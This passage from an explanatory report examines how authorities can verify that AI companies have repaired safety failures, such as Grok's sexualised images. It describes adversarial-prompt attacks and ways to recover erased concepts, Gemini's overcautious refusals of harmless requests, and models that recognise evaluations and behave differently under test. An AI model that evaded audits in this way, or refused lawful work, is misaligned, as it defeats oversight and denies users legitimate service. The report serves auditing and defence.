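The bound follows in two steps. An accepted answer must satisfy *L*(*y* | *x*) ≤ 2^(*kN*) · *G*(*y*), and the system has at most *T* chances to produce it. The probability that the complete system *M* returns *y* is therefore

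*M*(*y* | *x*) ≤ *T* · 2^(*kN*) · *G*(*y*)

The prompt doesn't appear on the right-hand side, so no choice of prompt can raise the bound. Suppose *k* allows *L*'s probability to be up to 100 times *G*'s per token, and *T* is 1. If *G* gives each token of a 20-token off-topic answer a probability of one in 1,000, the bound is (100/1,000)²⁰, or 10⁻²⁰. If *G* gives each token of an on-topic answer a probability of one in 20, the bound is above 1, so it doesn't restrict the answer.

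Emde and colleagues tested the method on Shakespeare's plays, computer science news and medical questions. When they set *k* so that the system wrongly rejected 10% of on-topic texts, 95% of the off-topic texts had a bound below one in ten billion. For the medical chatbot, achieving a bound of one in 100,000 on every off-topic text in the test set required rejecting 15% of the on-topic texts. The chatbot's score on a medical benchmark fell from 73.4% to 66.7% at that bound, and to 47.7% at one in ten billion.

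These bounds apply to each forbidden answer separately. Emde and colleagues recommend a bound of about one in a billion for an example service that receives ten requests per second and can tolerate one forbidden answer a year. But if a million different forbidden answers each had that probability, the service would produce one of them every 100 seconds on average. A real failure class can contain far more than a million answers. Adding up the bounds would solve this, but Emde and colleagues say the sum is intractable, so they take the worst bound over a finite set of examples.

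The same inequality does give a bound on the total if the acceptance threshold is a fixed number *K* instead of growing with the answer's length. Adding up over all forbidden answers then gives

*P*(output in *F* | *x*) ≤ *T* · 2^*K* · *G*(*F*)

where *G*(*F*) is the probability that the guide model writes anything forbidden. Testers can estimate this by sampling from the guide, and they don't have to worry about users' prompts because the guide never sees them. Three million samples without a failure would bound *G*(*F*) at one in a million, with 95% confidence. With *K* at 10 and *T* at 1, the probability of failure would be at most about 0.1% for every prompt.

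A fixed threshold works only for short answers. If *L* is typically twice as likely as *G* to write each token, a 10-token answer just passes with a *K* of 10, and a 20-token answer fails. Emde and colleagues let the threshold grow with length for this reason.

But because the guide doesn't see the prompt, it can't separate good uses of a response from bad ones. In one of the paper's examples, "Once a year" is a good answer to how often a tax report is due, but terrible advice on how often to shower. An image service would have the same problem with consent.

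### Guarantees for altered prompts

In an older approach, the guarantee applies to the prompt filter. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, studied attacks that add meaningless tokens to a harmful request so that a safeguard no longer recognises it. Their procedure, erase-and-check, deletes up to *d* tokens from the prompt in every permitted way, runs a filter on each shortened version, and blocks the prompt if the filter flags any of them.

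The proof is that if an attacker added at most *d* tokens, one of the shortened versions is exactly the original request, so a filter that flags the original will also catch the altered prompt, whatever the added tokens are. On harmful requests from AdvBench, one filter flagged 92% and another, trained on requests from that list, flagged 100%. The same detection rates are guaranteed for the altered versions. With up to 20 tokens erased from the end, the two filters passed 97% and 98% of harmless prompts.

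The number of checks depends on where the attacker may add tokens. If they are all at the end, a limit of 20 added tokens requires only 21 checks. If they can be scattered through a prompt of 100 tokens, a limit of three requires about 167,000 checks, and a limit of 20 requires more than 10²⁰.

The guarantee also covers only prompts that still contain the original request. An ordinary rewording replaces words instead of adding them, so the guarantee doesn't cover it. But Angell and colleagues found that rewording alone can make a failure far more likely.

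*Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that combines the results from many randomly shortened versions of a prompt. Its guarantee covers all variants that differ from the original prompt by at most a certain number of tokens. On Llama-3, the method cut the success rate of one family of automated attacks from 84.2% to 1.2% and scored 94.1% for usefulness on harmless requests. The 1.2% is a test result, so it doesn't guarantee protection against other kinds of attack.

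For image generators, *Certifying Concept Unlearning in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) comes closer to what a fix order would need. It covers models that engineers have edited to suppress a concept, such as a style or a person's identity. These models turn each prompt into a list of numbers, called an embedding. The paper gives a statistical upper bound on the probability that the concept reappears for embeddings anywhere in a continuous region around it. Unlike a fixed list of test prompts, the bound covers prompts that no tester has written. But a user may find a prompt whose embedding lies outside the region, where the bound doesn't apply.

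Other recent certificates don't cover every prompt either. *Lumos* (2025) certifies a range for the probability of a safe answer, using 50 randomly chosen attacks on each of ten harmful requests. For one small Llama model, the median lower limit was 57% and the median upper limit was 100%, so the certificate for a typical request was consistent with anything from frequent failure to none. *C-SafeGen* (2026) computes upper bounds on risk that hold with high probability for a specific model configuration. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) states that its certificate requires the model, its sampling settings, its standing instructions and the distribution of prompts to stay the same after certification. The distribution may include attacks, but users who invent new ones change it, so such a certificate can justify calling the failure class "bounded"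 but not "closed".

### Which classes are formal enough?

A guarantee for every prompt is easiest to give when a program can identify every failure exactly. Suppose the class is "any text that contains one of these 500 words". A filter that checks every finished answer and discards any that contain a listed word closes this class in the strict sense, even though the model still gives each word a probability above zero. An auditor can confirm this by reading the filter's code and checking that no output can bypass it.

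Exact copies of files on a list are also a class defined formally enough for a proof, and so is "any answer that is not on an approved list". Glukhov and colleagues discuss a system limited to approved inputs and outputs, in effect a large lookup table. Its provider could in principle check even the combinations of answers, though there might be too many to check in practice. Off-topic answers are a less formal class, but domain certification can at least bound the probability of each one.

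However, a formal definition can miss the harm. In several experiments, Nazeri and colleagues used failure classes defined by word lists. A few lines of code would completely close these classes, but the model could still give the same instructions in other words.

A program cannot yet recognise exactly which pictures belong to the class "a sexualised image of a real person without consent". Authorities and companies can decide whether borderline cases, such as pictures of people in leotards, count as "sexualised", but a program would still have to recognise those cases in any picture. Whether a face belongs to a real person and whether that person consented depend on facts outside the picture.

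A company could prove a substitute claim, for example that its system never releases a picture that a nudity detector scores above 0.1. This can be true for every prompt, but its value depends on the pictures that the detector scores wrongly. A detector that catches 99.9% of forbidden pictures in a random sample may still miss those that a persistent user finds after many attempts. Even with this proof, the company would still need adaptive tests of the detector.

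Blocking all realistic pictures of people would avoid the questions of identity and consent, but it would rule out most legitimate uses and still need a detector for people. Refusing all uploaded photographs needs no detector, and an auditor could easily verify it, but a user could still ask for a famous person by name.

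## Does removing the knowledge or the feature close the class?

A company can remove something a failure depends on instead of blocking the failure with filters. It can edit the trained model to erase the forbidden content, train a new model that never learns it, or withdraw the feature from the product.

### Erasing content from a language model

Engineers call the first approach machine unlearning. They train a finished language model further so that it loses some information and keeps the rest. One common method, gradient difference, adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to minimise

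−(loss on the texts to forget) + α · (loss on the texts to keep)

where the loss measures how badly the model predicts a text. The minus sign makes its predictions worse on the texts to forget, and α sets how strongly the training protects everything else.

A model that stops answering questions about a subject may have lost the information, or it may still contain the information and just not give it. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, propose a strict definition of removal:

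*I*(*U*(θ); *Y*) = 0

θ is the model's weights, *U* is the unlearning method, and *Y* is the correct answer to some question. *I* is the mutual information, which is zero when the weights contain no information about the answer. For example, the World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If it had been founded in 1949, successful unlearning would leave the same weights, apart from chance variation.

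Nobody can calculate this for a large model, so Deeb and Roger tested it indirectly. They collected facts that don't help predict one another, such as the years of unrelated events, and applied unlearning to all of them. Then they retrained the model on four fifths of the facts and asked it about the rest. The retraining couldn't teach the model the remaining fifth, so if the model recovered those answers, the information must still have been in the weights.

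They tried three unlearning methods, mainly on a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. For facts from the model's original training, accuracy after the retraining was at least 88% of what the original model scored after the same retraining. This ratio overstates the recovery a little, because the questions were multiple-choice and guessing among four options gives 25%. If the original model scored 60%, for example, a ratio of 88% would mean a score of 52.8%, which recovers about 79% of the original model's advantage over guessing. The methods had still hidden most of the information rather than removed it.

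Unlearning worked better on invented birthdays, which the researchers had taught the model in extra training. The ratio was below 35% for two of the three methods. A model that had never seen the birthdays scored up to 31.2% after the same retraining, so these two methods may have removed nearly all of the knowledge. A company that demonstrates unlearning on facts it added itself may therefore make the method look stronger than it is on facts from the original training.

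Deeb and Roger also built a positive control. They trained birthdays into the first half of a model's layers and applied unlearning only to the second half, so they knew the information was still there. The model's accuracy fell to 35%, and retraining brought it back up to 83%. So the test can find hidden information, at least in this case. But they say passing the test doesn't guarantee that the information has been removed, because a method might hide each fact in a different part of the model, and retraining on some facts wouldn't uncover the others.

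More recent work supports this. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) reports that "forgotten" information from news articles returned after 75 steps of further training on a small part of the same material. Some of that may be relearning, which Deeb and Roger's design avoids. *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026) warns that a model can pass the standard tests and still reveal the information when someone rewords the question. Rewording matters more for a fix order because any user can do it, whereas few can retrain a model.

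A chatbot could look up what its model has forgotten if it has a search tool, a memory of earlier conversations, or a collection of documents. The survey *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) concludes that testing the model is not enough to show that knowledge has been removed from such outside stores or will stay removed after later updates.

### Erasing a concept from an image model

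The equivalent for image generators is concept erasure, the kind of editing mentioned in section 7. It can target an object, an artistic style or a kind of content, such as nudity.

Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, distinguish two ways an edit can stop a model from drawing a concept. The edit may steer the prompt away from the concept and leave the underlying knowledge intact, or it may destroy the model's ability to draw the concept. Testing with ordinary prompts may not show which has happened, because the model draws something else in both cases.

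To tell them apart, the researchers tested seven erasure methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4, an openly available image generator, with ten objects and three artistic styles as the concepts to erase. They first tried ordinary prompts, then ran two automated searches for inputs that would bring the concept back. They used a classifier to check whether each picture showed the concept.

| Erasure method | Concept appears, ordinary prompts | Concept appears, more successful search | Unrelated concepts recognised |
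|---|---|---|---|
| STEREO | 0.0% | 6.3% | 52.8% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 6.5% | 52.2% |
| Task vector | 2.2% | 10.3% | 60.4% |
| ESD-u | 1.0% | 31.8% | 70.4% |
| RECE | 4.0% | 58.2% | 71.7% |
| ESD-x | 3.6% | 65.9% | 71.3% |
| UCE | 4.4% | 71.2% | 75.0% |

All seven methods look successful with ordinary prompts. A company that ran only that test could report that UCE had cut the failure to 4.4%, though a search brought the concept back in 71.2% of pictures. As the last column shows, the methods that resisted the searches best also left the models worst at drawing things the engineers weren't trying to erase.

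Even the thorough methods did worse on some other tests. When the edited models finished pictures that the original model had begun, the concept appeared in up to 21.2% of STEREO's pictures and 3.2% of gradient ascent's. In another test, the models filled in a missing part of a picture of the concept, and the classifier detected the concept 62% to 69% of the time, compared with 78% for the unedited model. That result is weak evidence, because the classifier assessed the whole picture, including the part that the testers had supplied.

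In *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026) audited edited models by altering their internal activations while they generated pictures. The audit included nudity, which was not one of the 13 concepts. Across the five erasure methods audited for nudity, it returned in 48% to 77% of tests, compared with 0% to 6% with matched random alterations.

These figures are exploratory, and each is the better result from two settings. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that the alterations also carried information from the original model, so some of the nudity may have come from the alterations rather than from what the edited model had kept. The same audit recovered little of most artistic styles and copyrighted characters, but they warn that a negative result applies only to the alterations they tried.

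Hardly anyone who uses an image generator through a website can retrain it or alter its activations, so recovering the content in a laboratory doesn't show that users can produce the failure. Deeb and Roger concede that safety may require only that the information is hard enough to reach. But if auditors can recover the content, somebody might get around the erasure, as with any other safeguard, and an authority should run the adaptive tests of section 5 on the finished product. If people can download the model, the laboratory result applies directly to them because they can do whatever the auditors did.

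Auditors need the weights of both the original and the edited model, a recovery procedure that has worked on a positive control, and a test of what else the model has lost. Clean pictures from the company's website can't replace any of these.

### Never learning the content

A company can also remove the forbidden content from its training data and train a new model on the rest. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this with texts related to biological threats, using language models of 6.9 billion parameters. Their strictest filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list, about 8% of the main training data.

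The researchers tested the models on publicly available questions that stand in for dangerous knowledge. The filtered models did no better than chance when they had to complete an answer without seeing a list of options. They showed no clear loss of general knowledge. They also substantially resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million tokens of text about the removed subject, more than ten times what the best methods applied after training could withstand.

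O'Brien and colleagues don't consider 10,000 steps a lot, because anyone who can run 100 could probably run many more. They expect good training material to be harder to obtain than computing time. Another of their results may matter more to a company that keeps its model on its own servers. Training on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid a method that suppresses knowledge after training, but had no effect on the filtered models. A company that relies on suppression could therefore bring the content back by accident when it updates its model.

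These were small models, but filtering may work better on larger ones. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) removed individual tokens about medicine, a harmless stand-in, instead of whole documents. At 1.8 billion parameters, models trained on the filtered data needed about 7,000 times as much computation to match the performance of unfiltered training on medical text. This slowdown grew with model size. A finite slowdown is evidence that filtering reduced the class rather than closed it.

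Filtering fails when the user supplies the missing content. When O'Brien and colleagues put a passage containing the answer into the prompt, the filtered models answered well. They note that someone who already has the passage may gain little from the model. This doesn't hold for image editing, because a user who uploads a photograph of a clothed person supplies that person's appearance but doesn't yet have the forbidden picture. A model that wasn't trained on images of that person can still produce the picture if it can draw the rest.

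Image models can also combine things they learned separately, so child-safety organisations recommend keeping pictures of children out of training data that includes adult sexual content. Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, tested that advice with a harmless stand-in, a child wearing glasses. The best of more than 20 automated detectors found 94% of the pictures of children in one dataset. At that rate, a dataset of billions of pictures would still contain millions of pictures of children after filtering.

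Filtering made the stand-in harder to produce, but 12 or fewer prompts were still enough to produce it with high probability. The researchers conclude that current filters give limited protection when a company keeps the model on its own servers and none when people can download it. Filtering also made the models less useful to lawful users. The filter wrongly flagged 35% of the pictures without children, and the resulting models were worse at drawing related subjects, such as playgrounds.

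Creţu and colleagues describe two earlier attempts with broader filters. The developers of Stable Diffusion 2 left out training images that a detector scored as very likely to be sexual, but other researchers later showed that the model could still produce explicit content. Another team trained a model on data without people and couldn't get it to generate them, but such a model is far less useful than any commercial one.

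O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering training data works for precise knowledge that comes from a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as writing toxic text. Other groups had found that removing toxic text from training data sometimes made models easier to misuse. Nobody seems to have settled whether nudity is more like precise knowledge or a general tendency. Stable Diffusion 2 gives some reason to doubt that filtering works for nudity, though the detector may be at fault rather than filtering itself.

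To verify this kind of repair, an auditor can inspect the training data as well as the model's outputs. If a random sample of 3,000 pictures from a filtered set of a billion contains no forbidden ones, the full set could still contain up to a million, by the rule of three at 95% confidence. The auditor should also measure how many known forbidden pictures the filter catches, and then test the model, because it may be able to combine permitted pictures into a forbidden one.

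Filtering is also too slow for an urgent order. O'Brien and colleagues' two-stage filter used less than 1% of the computation that training took, but a company that has already trained its model has to repeat the training. Until then, the old model can keep producing the failure unless the company withdraws it.

### Withdrawing the function

In 2015, Jacky Alciné, a Black software engineer, reported that Google Photos had labelled pictures of him and a friend as gorillas. Google apologised and said it was working on longer-term fixes. Wired's *When It Comes to Gorillas, Google Photos Remains Blind* (2018) found that one fix had been to remove gorillas and some other primates from the labels the service could use.

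The New York Times tested Google Photos again in 2023 with 44 images, along with comparable products from Apple, Amazon and Microsoft. The AI Incident Database keeps the article. That May, PetaPixel's *Google's Photos App is Still Unable to Find Gorillas* (2023) reported that the label was still missing, eight years after the original failure.

Google Photos sorted pictures rather than generating them, but its removal of the "gorilla" label is an example of closure in the strict sense. If the app can't return that label, no photograph can receive it, though the rest of the system may be as likely as before to confuse people with animals. Removing the label closes the class "labels a person as a gorilla", but the broader class "gives a person an insulting label" stays open if other offensive labels remain on the list.

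An outsider can easily verify such a withdrawal by testing the label's legitimate use on pictures of real gorillas, because the test looks for something that used to happen nearly every time. Suppose the app used to recognise 90% of them. If the label still worked, the chance of the app missing ten unrelated pictures in a row would be 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. Ten misses are very strong evidence that the label no longer works, whereas 3,000 prompts without a failure only show that the rate of a rare failure is probably below 0.1%.

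Google made a much larger withdrawal in February 2024. Axios' *Google pauses AI image generation after diversity controversies* (2024) reports that users had complained about pictures from Google's chatbot Gemini that showed Black founding fathers and a female pope. Raghavan, the Google executive responsible, wrote in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024) that the company had paused Gemini's generation of images of people while it worked on the problem. The feature had launched three weeks earlier.

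The pause stopped the disputed pictures by stopping all pictures of people, including the great majority nobody had complained about. A tester could check it by asking for ordinary portraits. But a rule against pictures of people is harder to verify than a missing label, because the system still has to recognise which requests or pictures include people. A street scene with a small figure in the background might get through. Switching off the whole image generator avoids that problem, and the tester only needs to check that no route to it remains.

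Canada's recommendation to suspend Grok's image generator would have been equally simple to check, but lawful users would have lost much more than people who could no longer search their photos for "gorilla", which probably few missed. Lawful users lose the most when the forbidden output is a small part of what the withdrawn function does, as with most image generators. Withdrawal also closes the class only until the function returns, and the company then has to show that the new version is safe.

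### Counting what lawful users lose

A system that refuses everything would pass every test for harmful output, which is why the campaign in section 5 included harmless requests. The simplest measure for such a companion test is the false refusal rate:

false refusal rate = lawful requests refused / lawful requests made

Refusals can become a problem even when the company doesn't intend them. Michigan Public (2024) reports that Google had tuned Gemini to avoid the violent or sexually explicit images of real people that earlier generators had produced. According to *Google explains what went wrong with Gemini's image generation capabilities*, Google said the model became "way more cautious than we intended" and refused some harmless prompts. Those refusals would have passed a test for explicit images.

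Anthropic published a related figure for the final version of its safeguards in section 5, which refused 0.05% of requests in real use. A service with 100 million requests a day would refuse 50,000 of them daily at that rate, though some of those refusals would be justified. The figure is a good sign for ordinary users, but we can learn little from it about people whose lawful requests come close to the forbidden class.

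Suppose one request in 1,000 is lawful but close to the failure class, such as a request to edit a holiday photo of oneself in swimwear. If the system refuses half of these and nothing else, its overall refusal rate is only 0.05%. So testers need a separate set of lawful requests near the class, which for sexualised images could include medical illustrations, classical paintings and pictures of swimmers. They should run this set on the system before and after the repair, using the same definition of a refusal.

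This test usually needs far fewer requests than the test for harmful output, because wrongful refusals tend to be more common than the failures that remain after a repair. If a system refuses 40 of 400 independent lawful requests, the estimated refusal rate is 10%, with a 95% interval of about 7% to 13%. That is precise enough to show whether a repair has made a serious difference to lawful users.

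Stricter safeguards can greatly reduce a model's performance. The medical chatbot in section 7 lost about a third of its benchmark score under its tightest guarantee. An authority that sees only the guarantees would prefer that version, even though a doctor who uses the chatbot might not.

An edited image model usually draws a different picture instead of refusing, so its false refusal rate could be zero even if it had become useless. Testers should check whether the picture shows what the user asked for, as Lu and colleagues did with unrelated concepts. The model drew recognisable pictures of those concepts 52.2% of the time after gradient ascent and 75.0% of the time after UCE.

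*Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026) gives a more extreme example. One existing method, SAeUron, scored 100% on erasure, but the model's score for general image generation fell from 25.75 to 14.07. The paper's own method scored 96.83% on erasure and kept the general score at 24.57. The researchers were testing their own method against others, so an independent test might be less favourable to it. But if a company published only the erasure scores, SAeUron would look like the better repair, and users would have to discover the damage to general image generation themselves.

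## Does the result hold for the system people use, and for how long?

A test result applies to the system that answered the prompts. Testers might find no failures using paid accounts in London in March, but someone with a free account in Toronto in June may get different filters or a different model. Even a sound test may therefore not cover the system most people use.

### Routes, accounts and countries

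In January 2026, users could reach Grok in three ways: by tagging the @Grok account in a public thread on X, by opening the chatbot built into X, or by going to xAI's standalone app or website. xAI says it repaired the first on 8 January and the other two on 14 January (section 1).

A tester can test the wrong system without noticing. According to the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, the "Edit Image" button that xAI added to pictures on X sent users to grok.com, where standalone Grok did the editing. On 15 January, Matthews (2026) reported in The Washington Times that free users could still edit pictures with an edit button on X, a day after X had said that only paying subscribers could do so. If the button still led to grok.com, the newspaper had tested the standalone product, which X's announcement didn't mention. In that case, the result still matters to the people in the pictures, but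 it doesn't show whether the limit on the @Grok account worked.

The date of the standalone repair is also uncertain. A timeline by Futurism cites reports from Wired, Bellingcat and The Verge that the app and website were still producing photorealistic nude images of real people on 15 January, including in the UK. xAI's block may have worked poorly, or it may have taken longer to reach every user. Without xAI's records, an outsider can't tell which.

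Nine reporters carried out the Reuters re-test mentioned in section 2 and found a similar split between routes. LexisNexis' version of the story, *Elon Musk's Grok still produces sexualised images at times*, reports that the public account no longer produced sexualised pictures in such large numbers, but the chatbot still made them on request. Testing only the public account would have made the repair look much better than it was.

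xAI had not assessed the privacy risks of @Grok separately, because it regarded the account as merely "an alternative means of access" to services it had already assessed. The Commissioner disagreed, since @Grok posts its pictures where everyone in the thread can see them, and most of the reported abuse happened there. The same objection applies to testing. Two routes can share a model and still have different filters, features and limits.

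From 8 January, @Grok made no pictures for people without a subscription, so a test of @Grok with free accounts would have found no failures even if xAI had removed every filter. The next day, Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) reported that the standalone app still made pictures for free.

X's announcement of 14 January set different rules for different places. The limit on editing pictures through the Grok account applied to all users, but X said it was blocking the generation of pictures of real people in revealing clothing only in "jurisdictions where it's illegal" (Kapoor, 2026, *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*). Reuters reported in the South African Sunday Times that xAI did not name those jurisdictions. Reuters also reported that Grok had still made sexualised images privately until that Wednesday, and that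 by Thursday this seemed to have stopped "at least in certain geographies".

A regulator who tests from an office in a blocked country may therefore see only refusals, which is not enough to verify compliance with some orders. The Dutch court's ban, for example, protects people who live in the Netherlands, but a user in a country without a block can still upload photographs of them. Whoever checks compliance with that order needs testers in countries where such pictures are legal.

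Three routes, free and paid accounts, three countries and three functions (pictures from a description, edits of an uploaded photograph, and video) make 54 combinations. At 300 prompts each, a tester needs 16,200. If none produces a failure, the tester can bound the failure rate in each combination at 1%. Pooling the results gives a bound of about 0.02%, but only for users spread across the combinations in the same way as the test. If the company can document that several combinations use the same model and filters, the authority can test one of them thoroughly and spot-check the others.

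Published test results can also cover a different version of a model from the one people use. Pandey, Pandey and Raghu (2026), in *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, tested the language model that Apple lets outside developers build into their apps. Apple's report covers a specialised version that developers can't use. The version they can use refused to summarise 18.4% of 310 harmless texts, while three comparable models refused none. Pandey and colleagues don't dispute Apple's results, which may be correct for the version Apple tested.

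### Is the same model still answering?

Weeks after a test, an authority may want to know whether the company has changed the model behind its website. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treat this as a comparison of two sets of outputs. The tester sends the same prompts to both systems, or to one system at two times, and collects several answers to each prompt. The null hypothesis is that both sets come from the same probability distribution.

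One way to compare them is the maximum mean discrepancy:

MMD² = average similarity within set A + average similarity within set B − 2 · average similarity between A and B

One simple measure of similarity is the number of positions at which two answers have the same character. If one model wrote both sets, answers from different sets should be about as similar as answers from the same set, and the total should be close to zero. To find out how far from zero the total could be by chance, a program can shuffle the labels A and B many times and recalculate the total each time.

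With an average of ten samples per prompt, the test had a median power of 77.4% across various changes to a model, so it usually detected a change but missed quite a few. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial services that claimed to run Meta's Llama models. Eleven gave answers distributed differently from those of the models Meta had released.

*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied the same test to three resellers of well-known models and found further mismatches. But it notes that passing the test doesn't certify that a reseller is running the right model, because the test covers only the sampled prompts.

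A company could also replace the model for some requests and not others. *API-TAIL* (2026), a paper from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, presents a method for detecting this. The tester needs a copy of the model that the provider claims to run, and uses it to calculate how surprising each returned answer is:

*z* = Σ (*s* − *H*) / √(Σ σ²), summed over the answer's tokens

Here *s* is the surprise at each token (the negative logarithm of its probability), *H* is its mean under the claimed model, and σ² is its variance. An honest provider may use a different temperature or other settings, which shifts the scores of all its answers together. The method first adjusts for this shift, then counts the answers that still score above 3. It flags the provider if there are more of these than an honest provider's settings would explain.

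The researchers tried it on 26 services they had classified as honest, and it wrongly flagged each one at most 6.9% of the time. To measure detection, they mixed in answers from other models. The table gives the chance of detection when the claimed model was Qwen3.8-27B and the requests resembled an ordinary user's.

| Source of the other answers | 10% replaced, 200 requests | 25% replaced, 200 requests | 10% replaced, 400 requests |
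|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, from another company | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash, a smaller relative | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, the previous version, from an outside provider | 69% | 98% | 93% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, from its developer's own service | 0% | 7% | 0% |

The last row is probably the most relevant to a fix order. A repaired model and its unrepaired predecessor may be even more alike than two successive versions, so a company could send some users to the unrepaired model without the test detecting it. Adapted versions of Gao and colleagues' test and of another method detected nothing when 10% of the answers were replaced. That comparison comes from the developers of a competing method.

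At the worst false-alarm rate of 6.9%, an authority that ran the test monthly would have a 58% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. An alarm is a good reason to repeat the safety tests, but not to impose a penalty.

Outsiders can't get a copy of most commercial models, but they can look for changes in a service by comparing its answers with its earlier ones. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to do this using prompts on which two tokens are nearly tied for most probable, because a slight change to the model can then change which token it returns. The paper reports costs about 30 times lower than those of existing methods, so an authority could afford to run such a check often.

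These model identity tests were all developed for text, and Gao and colleagues left image generators to future work. The tests rely mostly on ordinary prompts, which a filter for forbidden images lets through, so a company could switch off the filter and still pass. An authority can use an identity test to decide when to repeat the test for the failure, but not as a substitute for it.

### What more access adds

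In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) distinguish several levels of access for outside auditors. Each helps with a different part of checking a repair.

| Access | What auditors get | What it adds for a fix order |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Prompts and outputs | Tests of what a user can obtain |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as token probabilities | Estimates of failures too rare to observe |
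| White-box | Weights and activations, and the ability to retrain the model | Checks on whether erased content is still there |
| Outside-the-box | Documents, code, training data, internal test results | Earlier failed tests, and a record of what changed |

Casper and colleagues argue that auditors with only black-box access can miss problems and struggle to explain the ones they find. To address companies' worry that deeper access would leak their models, they suggest letting auditors either run experiments remotely, without a copy of the weights, or work on the company's premises under legal restrictions.

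An auditor with deeper access still needs ordinary accounts. Examining the weights in a secure room shows the model without the website's filters and account rules. That model may have lost the forbidden content while the public website runs an older copy. The auditor therefore needs to check that the website runs the same model, for instance by comparing outputs from the secure room with outputs from ordinary accounts.

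### When a test looks like a test

A provider can often recognise its testers. It may have given them special accounts or notice a new account sending hundreds of requests for forbidden material. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) lists "benchmark evasion" as one way a provider could hide that it has replaced a model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) calls for test prompts that look like ordinary traffic, so that the provider can't spot them and send them to a different model.

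An authority can check for special treatment by running the same test from accounts the company knows about and from accounts it doesn't. Suppose each group sends 1,000 requests and the test finds 12 failures, all on the unknown accounts. If the system treated both groups alike, the chance of that would be about one in 4,000. The difference may still have an innocent explanation, such as a new filter that the company has so far given only to some accounts.

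Account bans also complicate testing. X told the Canadian Commissioner that it suspended users who repeatedly asked for forbidden content, so a real user might get only a few attempts. A tester whose account is exempt from bans will measure the filters but overestimate what one person can do, while a tester without an exemption may be banned before finishing the test. Spreading the requests over many ordinary accounts is more realistic, but it costs more and the authority may need legal permission.

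A language model can also recognise a test from the text it receives, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use, and asked models which were which. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, meaning that, given one test and one real conversation, it would rate the test as more test-like 83% of the time. Guessing would score 0.5, and the human baseline was 0.92. Newer models may well be better at this.

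A clean result is worth less if the model recognises the test and behaves differently because of it, though a model may recognise a test without changing its behaviour. Suppose a model recognises 80% of a tester's 3,000 prompts and always refuses those. Only the other 600 show how it treats users, so the upper confidence bound on its failure rate for users rises from 0.1% to 0.5%. If it recognises and refuses all 3,000, the test gives no bound on that rate.

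To check whether a system behaves differently when it detects a test, testers can put the same request in two forms, one that resembles a test and one that resembles a real conversation. If the system fails much more often on the realistic form, the authority should disregard the results from the test-like form. An image generator that only turns a description into a picture is unlikely to reason about who is asking, but many products, including Grok, use a language model to interpret the request.

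### After the next update

A safety test can also go out of date. Grok first generated images in August 2024 with another company's model. xAI replaced that model with its own, Aurora, in December 2024, and replaced Aurora with Grok Imagine in July 2025. X's privacy assessment covered Aurora, and X did not update it for Grok Imagine until March 2026, about eight months after the switch. By then, people had used Grok Imagine to make the images that led to the fix orders.

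Even an update unrelated to the failure can undo a repair. As section 8 described, O'Brien and colleagues found that further training on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid one method of suppressing dangerous knowledge. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues found that training chatbots on common, harmless sets of instructions made them more willing to answer harmful requests. Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues report in *Unstable Unlearning* (2024) that training image generators on seemingly unrelated images can bring back a concept that engineers had erased.

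These experiments left out the safety work that a careful company would repeat after retraining a model, so we can't infer from them how often a commercial update brings a failure back. But even a small risk adds up over many updates. If a company releases an update every two weeks and each has a 2% chance of undoing the repair, there is a 41% chance that at least one will do so within a year.

Running the entire test campaign every two weeks would be too expensive. The company can match the tests to the change instead.

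| What changed | What to run again |
|---|---|
| Anything | All prompts that have ever produced the failure, a fresh sample of requests near the class, some harmless requests, and a brief check of every route and account type |
| The model | All of the above, a new adaptive campaign, and a recovery test if the repair erased content |
| A filter | All of the above for any change, and a set of confirmed failures to measure how many the filter misses |
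| A feature, route or country | A full test of the new combination before users get it |

The fresh sample guards against the overfitting described in section 5. The brief check of every route can catch simple mistakes, such as an update that leaves the filter off in the app. The company should also record which version each result belongs to, so that an authority can later tell whether a failure comes from a version that passed.

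IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reports that in June 2026 a Wired investigation found explicit images of well-known women on Grok's website. xAI removed the links Wired had found. If Grok made the images before the January repairs, xAI had failed to delete old material. If it made them afterwards, either the repairs had never covered them or an update had undone the repairs. Records of when each image was made, and by which version of Grok, would help distinguish these possibilities.

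### Sampling what people really make

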